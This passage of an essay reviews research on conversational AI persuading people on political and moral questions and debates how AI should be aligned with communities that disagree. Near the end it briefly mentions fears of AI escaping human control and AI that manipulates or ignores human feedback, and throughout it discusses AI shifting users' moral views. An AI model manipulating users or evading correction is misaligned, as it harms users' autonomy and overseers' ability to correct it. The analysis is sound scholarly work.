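A larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), directly compared facts with moral reframing. The researchers had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including moral reframing, storytelling and deep canvassing. The basic strategy told the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

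Instructing a model to provide information moved opinions most, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for the original opinion, added less than half a point on average.

This counts against the idea that moral reframing is generally the best strategy for an AI, but it doesn't show that reframing fails where values differ. The results are averages over hundreds of issues, many of which were probably disputes about facts. Luttrell found that practical arguments were least persuasive to people who held their opinion for moral reasons, and an average over everyone could hide that difference. Reframing also requires knowing what the listener values, and the personal information in this experiment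 doesn't seem to have included a questionnaire about moral values.

In November 2024, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026, *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to talk to GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. GPT-4o was given each person's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and told to argue from the values that mattered most to that person. After about six exchanges, support for transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the measure. A week later, the effect was much weaker.

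No group had a conversation that ignored their values, so the experiment can't show that the matching helped. In the transcripts, the researchers found that people changed their views more when the AI's arguments fitted their values more closely. But, as with the arguments on ChangeMyView, the cause could run the other way. People also dropped out more often when they had to talk to the AI (12.2 per cent, against 1.5 per cent in the control group). If opponents of transgender rights were most likely to leave, those who stayed would look more supportive. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

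Other findings on tailored messages conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's traits, including their moral foundations, could change attitudes. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes newer experiments in which neither customised messages nor conversations with a chatbot worked better than a single basic argument. The result about conversations also contradicts the 2025 British experiments, where talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

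### Changing how people weigh rules and consequences

A policy argument can succeed without changing anyone's general moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change that outlook in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever would produce the most overall well-being. The same model could do both, so its arguments may reflect only what someone has set it to argue.

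The first experiment had 124 participants and three stages:

1. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and then judged it again.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better result overall, and in the other half it wouldn't. Someone who rejects the harm in both kinds is relying on rules, while someone who accepts it only when the result is better is relying on consequences. The researchers used this difference to score each tendency separately.

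Each version strengthened the tendency it argued for. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and 0.98 in their reliance on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time and had talked through each one with the AI, so they may have remembered their earlier conclusions. New dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test of whether they had internalised the principles.

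Most people care about both keeping moral rules and preventing suffering, so even a lasting change would probably be a change in how they rank values they already hold, which is the second degree of distance. For the third degree, an AI would have to make someone like Stevenson's cold B start caring about the poor, and these dilemmas didn't test whether it could.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether such discussions also affect political opinions. Participants who talked to the rule-based version relied more on rules than a control group did. People who relied more on rules were less favourable to nearly all of 11 proposed policies, which ranged from abortion rights to gun restrictions and compulsory military service. The researchers think that rule-minded people prefer not to take responsibility for a change that might be wrong. But they didn't randomly assign how much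 people relied on rules, so this link is only a correlation, and the discussions may not have caused the lower support. The version that argued from consequences made people rely more on consequences, but this had no detectable effect on their support for any of the policies.

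## What follows for aligning AI with communities that disagree?

A company whose AI system can change people's moral judgements has to decide what the system should say to users who disagree with one another. Alignment means making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Some researchers would align AI with whatever people would agree on if they thought about it well enough. Others doubt that people would ever agree, and would let each community adapt AI systems to its own norms.

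### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early proposal of the first kind. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

Moral wishes can rest on mistakes too. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

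Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everybody. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. It would then act only where these wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, supposes that nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but not impose a choice of pizza topping.

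Yudkowsky did not want to settle disagreements by majority vote. If 60 per cent of humanity had a weak and confused preference, 10 per cent with a strong and settled opposing one might cancel it out. Arbital points out that a small number of animal-rights activists could therefore protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting them. But giving extra weight to strong preferences could also reward people like Caligula. If the bargaining starts from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator, a few people who sincerely want everyone else to suffer can demand huge concessions in return for not getting their way. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that the bargaining should not start from such a lottery.

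### Sewing a quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject an assumption they find behind CEV and much other work on alignment. The assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can keep to describe a flat plane or change to describe a surface like a sphere's. Leibo and colleagues similarly want to see what AI safety looks like without assuming that people will converge.

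They take their guiding image from Rorty, who wrote that moral progress is more like "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" than like getting a clearer view of something true. The patches are communities with different norms, and the stitches are conventions and institutions, such as courts and legislatures, that allow the communities to live together. *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an index of the group's work, lists Rorty's pragmatism as a major theme of the group's papers on AI.

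Their evidence against convergence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They also argue that people can't tell from the inside which of their own rules are important. Suppose a village scolds children equally for stealing and for whistling after dark. A girl who grows up there will feel that both are wrong, and she won't be able to tell from that feeling which rule other peoples share.

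Leibo and colleagues extend this doubt to factual questions, because communities also differ over what counts as good evidence. But they later separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and they need that distinction. The question of whether cutting makes girls ill has the same answer for the Kikuyu mother and her visitor. An AI system that treated it as a matter of local custom would withhold a fact the mother might act on.

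The paper is also somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone, and CEV would leave options open where humanity is still undecided. Some readers made a similar objection when the authors posted a version online. One author replied that anyone who builds CEV has to judge from inside their own culture which wishes agree, and that people elsewhere won't be able to tell this from an imposition.

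The two approaches also differ over consent. Suppose the Kikuyu mother would give up the custom after years of reflection. CEV could count her as an opponent of it today, although nobody has persuaded her. Yudkowsky warned people not to treat their friends this way, and wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent machine. Leibo and colleagues would leave the mother and her neighbours to argue it out, and they propose four principles for AI systems that have to work among people who are still arguing:

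1. **Contextual grounding.** Developers should give AI systems information about where they are and whom they are serving. People talk differently in a library and a casino, but a model that sees only a typed question has to be bland enough for the library.
2. **Community customisation.** Each community should be able to shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
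3. **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
4. **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how AI behaves, so that no single body decides for everyone.

The company that makes the underlying model would still maintain basic safety limits. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same four principles. Its authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a research paper, not a statement of company policy.

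### Three towns and a care home

Customisation is one way to handle disagreement. Another is to build a single model that can represent several views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of model that do this:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, which is the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.
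- A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the members of some chosen population would.

Suppose three towns, each with 1,000 adults, disagree about whether it is wrong to put a frail parent in a care home when a grown child could look after her. In the hill town 90 per cent say it is wrong, in the port 50 per cent, and in the mining town 20 per cent. Altogether, 1,600 of the 3,000 adults, or 53 per cent, say it is wrong.

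Suppose every adult in the three towns rates a model's replies, and each prefers replies that share her own opinion. A model trained to please the majority will answer in every town that care homes are wrong, and four-fifths of the mining town will disagree. If the mining town had 2,000 adults, only 1,800 of the 4,000 adults in the three towns (45 per cent) would say care homes are wrong, so the model would give the opposite answer everywhere, including in the hill town, where nobody had changed their mind.

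| Method | Hill town (90% say wrong) | Port (50%) | Mining town (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the overall majority | "Wrong" | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |
| Overton pluralism | Both views | Both views | Both views |
| Steerable pluralism | The view the user asks for | The view the user asks for | The view the user asks for |
| Distributional pluralism, matched to each town | "Wrong" in 9 conversations out of 10 | "Wrong" in 5 out of 10 | "Wrong" in 2 out of 10 |
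| Community customisation | Probably "wrong" | Whatever the port can agree on | Probably "not wrong" |

The second row assumes that the developer counts opinion across all three towns. If she counted only views with at least 15 per cent support in the user's own town, the answer would omit the hill town's minority view. But if she sets the threshold too low, the model may present a crank's opinion as a serious rival to a well-supported one.

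Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a population, for example to test a survey. But it makes for strange advice, because two sisters in the port could ask the same question about their mother and receive opposite answers. A steerable model avoids this if both sisters ask for the same perspective, but it may give them a stereotype of that perspective.

Unlike the other methods, community customisation settles who decides how the assistant answers, and a town could then choose any of the others. Most people in the hill town might think care homes are wrong and still want an assistant that gives no opinion on them. The port could ask for an assistant that presents both views.

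An assistant that gives a town's preferred answer may not share the town's reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares how language models make decisions for different organisations, found that in one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process. One assistant might tell the hill town that care homes are wrong because children owe their parents care, and another might say they are wrong because they are badly run. Only the first would still object if the homes were well run.

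Researchers have begun to build pluralistic models. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with models for particular communities, then used another model to summarise their answers. The *Overton* paper instead trains one small model to cover several views by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a more modest route, since long replies from ordinary models typically include a few perspectives already.

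### Where models stop matching people

Language models reproduce human moral judgements best when people agree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent of two asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many judgements as they had from Reddit users, then compared how often the users and the model judged the behaviour acceptable.

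The best GPT models differed from the Reddit users by 25 percentage points on average, and Claude models by 28. The models came close where at least nine in ten users agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 points where users were almost evenly divided. On a dilemma that split people 50/50, a model with that error would give one answer 84 per cent of the time.

Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured agreement. Anyone who always gives the same answer will be 5 points away from a crowd that splits 95/5 in its favor and 50 points away from a crowd that splits evenly, however wise the answer is. So the result shows that models' answers hide disagreement, which matters to a user who takes one reply as the general view, but it doesn't show that models judge hard cases badly.

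The models drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their judgements. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in each explanation into 60 types. The models' ten most frequent values made up 82 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35 per cent for the humans' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and under 6 per cent of the humans'. A daughter in the hill town might therefore read a great deal about her right to choose and little about what her neighbours think she owes her mother. When the researchers prompted models with profiles of the values people usually mention on each topic, the match with human judgements improved by 64 per cent.

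The study's human judgements came from commenters on one Reddit forum, who do not represent people in general, and newer models have overtaken some of those it tested, including o1 and GPT-4o-mini. The Reddit users also judged the original posts, whereas the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to prevent the models from recognising the posts. A check with human readers suggested that the rewriting kept the main facts.

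### What people expect of a machine

Matching human judgements may be the wrong aim if people want AI to behave differently from humans. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people were more willing for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save several. In another experiment, people were more likely to say that an AI should divide scarce resources fairly, even if a different division would do more good.

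Chen and Xie asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Among those who read about a repairman at the switch, 71 per cent thought it permissible for him to divert the train. The share was the same for an advanced repair robot, but fell to 62 per cent when the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Of those asked about the engineers, 63 per cent thought it permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train.

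Every robot has programmers, so people probably learned little from the extra words, which may have made them think about somebody planning a death. The drop for the programmed robot was statistically significant, but the drop for the engineers was borderline, and a single trolley problem is limited evidence about advice on care homes. But the experiment suggests that the hill town's council could get different answers if it asked residents what a good neighbour should say, what an assistant should say, and what a company should program an assistant to say.

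### The daughter who disagrees with her town

Suppose a woman in the hill town is among the 10 per cent who think a care home can be the right choice, and she asks the town's assistant what to do about her mother. If the assistant follows local opinion, it will tell her what most of her neighbours would, as often as she asks. An assistant that followed local opinion in Ruth's slave society would tell Ruth that her accusations were out of place.

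Such an assistant could do harm by persuading only a few people. In the imaginary East village, 30 families pledged to stop and everyone else followed, but no other family would have stopped unless at least 25 others did. If an assistant had talked six families out of the pledge, only the remaining 24 would have stopped.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that norms can change from below, as habits drift, and from above, for instance through a court ruling. They also argue that people don't simply conform, but move between several communities in a day and work out for themselves what suits someone like them. Under the principle of continual adaptation, an assistant would keep up with such changes. But if it learns from approval, the satisfied majority will outweigh the unhappy few, so it will accept a new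 morality only after people have established it without its help.

The framework also limits what a community can ask for, which would presumably rule out an assistant that helped owners manage their slaves. One reader worried about communities that regard an atrocity as essential to their culture. The paper denies that anything goes and mentions the widespread condemnation of war crimes, but it treats such condemnations as principles that particular political systems defend for practical reasons, not as timeless values. That position is consistent, but it can't help Ruth if every political system she lives under accepts slavery.

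Laukkonen and colleagues offer the daughter more protection, because they want individual users as well as communities to decide what an AI system should pursue. They distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that others define or enforce on her behalf. The daughter could then choose an assistant that helps her think the question through, or one that flatters her by agreeing with her. A sensible compromise would let the town set the assistant's default manner but not withhold arguments that a resident asks to hear.

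### Who counts as the town?

Daniel, who wanted his dead brother's house, was right or wrong depending on whether his village or his nation counted as his community. The developer of an AI assistant has to decide which community counts when designing it. If the assistant infers the daughter's values from her address, it will be wrong about one resident in ten in the hill town, and in the port the address won't help it infer them at all. Her age, religion and family history might improve the guess, but the developer would have to collect this private information. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk and suggest safeguards such as processing the data on the user's device.

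Their main answer to the boundary problem is polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap and nobody has to identify a single correct community. The daughter's conversation might come under her own settings, the rules of the hospital that provides the assistant, the developer's limits and national law. This is realistic, because people already live under several authorities at once. But the hospital may want neutral information while the town council wants the assistant to recommend care at home. The paper says little about which authority should prevail, and whoever ranks them will in effect decide which community counts.

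### Must everyone accept the procedures?

Courts and legislatures could settle the dispute between the hospital and the council if people go along with their decisions. Leibo and colleagues argue that communities with different moralities can obey the same courts without all approving of them. The losing side may obey a judge because it thinks the process was legitimate. A government may force people to comply, as the American federal government did over school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. Powerful groups may uphold a system because they benefit from it, and others may go along out of habit.

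This explains how people who disagree manage to live together, but it doesn't justify any particular arrangement. Force, profit and habit could hold Ruth's slave society together too. Leibo and colleagues also object that searching for one true set of values risks becoming coercive, but that objection is weaker if their own stitches can include coercion. They would have to say when coercion is acceptable, which is itself a moral question that divides communities.

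Legitimacy is more promising, because it can give the losing side a reason to comply even when nobody forces them. It also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Even if the hill town's assistant is right about care homes, residents could still object that a foreign company had no right to decide what the assistant tells them.

One hope for CEV, described on Arbital, is that people can agree on it as a method before anyone knows the result, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let experiments decide. The comparison helps only if communities already agree on what makes reflection good, and people in the traditions MacIntyre describes would not. Leibo and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper and treat rationality itself as a norm that varies between cultures. If they are right, people would have to agree on how to reason before CEV could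 uncover any agreement on values.

Some readers thought the framework too mild for the dangers ahead, because they expected AI systems to escape human control within about a decade. One author replied that the possible harm from inappropriate behaviour will grow as people give AI more authority, and that lessons from today's chatbots will carry over. This reply assumes people will still be able to correct the systems. The paper considers AI that manipulates or ignores human feedback, and recommends decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but gives little detail about how to build it.

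### Agreeing on a job instead of a morality

People who disagree about morality often agree about how someone should do a job. A Catholic and an atheist may want much the same things from an accountant. Some alignment researchers therefore propose that the people affected by an AI system agree on norms for each role it fills, and that engineers then make it follow those norms. The hospital's assistant, for example, might have to explain the options and their costs, ask what the mother wants, and avoid campaigning. The daughter and her neighbours could both accept these norms without agreeing about care homes.

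Under this approach, 60 per cent of a community could adopt norms for a role that exploit the other 40 per cent. Norms designed for humans can also fail when machines follow them. For example, many countries let any citizen write to her representative, which works partly because letters take time to write, but an AI lobbyist could send a million in a morning. The approach could also keep today's norms from changing. Supporters answer that AI systems could point out contradictions in a community's rules and suggest revisions, but leave people to decide whether to adopt them.

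An AI system might also mediate while the towns write their norms. It could collect residents' opinions privately, draft a statement that both sides might accept, and revise it in response to their criticisms. In the port, it might find that nearly everyone opposes moving a parent against her will, even though they disagree about the rest.

The towns would need a way to check such a mediator, because AI systems can be more persuasive than expert human debaters. They could test it by assigning similar groups of residents to mediators set to favour different sides. If each group endorsed whatever its mediator favoured, the agreement would come mostly from the mediator rather than from views the residents already shared.

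Developers already write rules for how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe published specifications of such rules, and training in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles. Drawing on frameworks from leading AI developers and on draft regulations, they also list the harms that safety work tries to prevent, including subliminal influence, deceptive persuasion and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

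Those categories cover manipulation, but not an honest, well-argued case for the majority's morality. The hill town's assistant could make that case to the daughter every evening without deceiving her. A rule for contested moral questions therefore has to specify whether an assistant may argue for a side unprompted, and whether it must stop when the user tells it to drop the subject.
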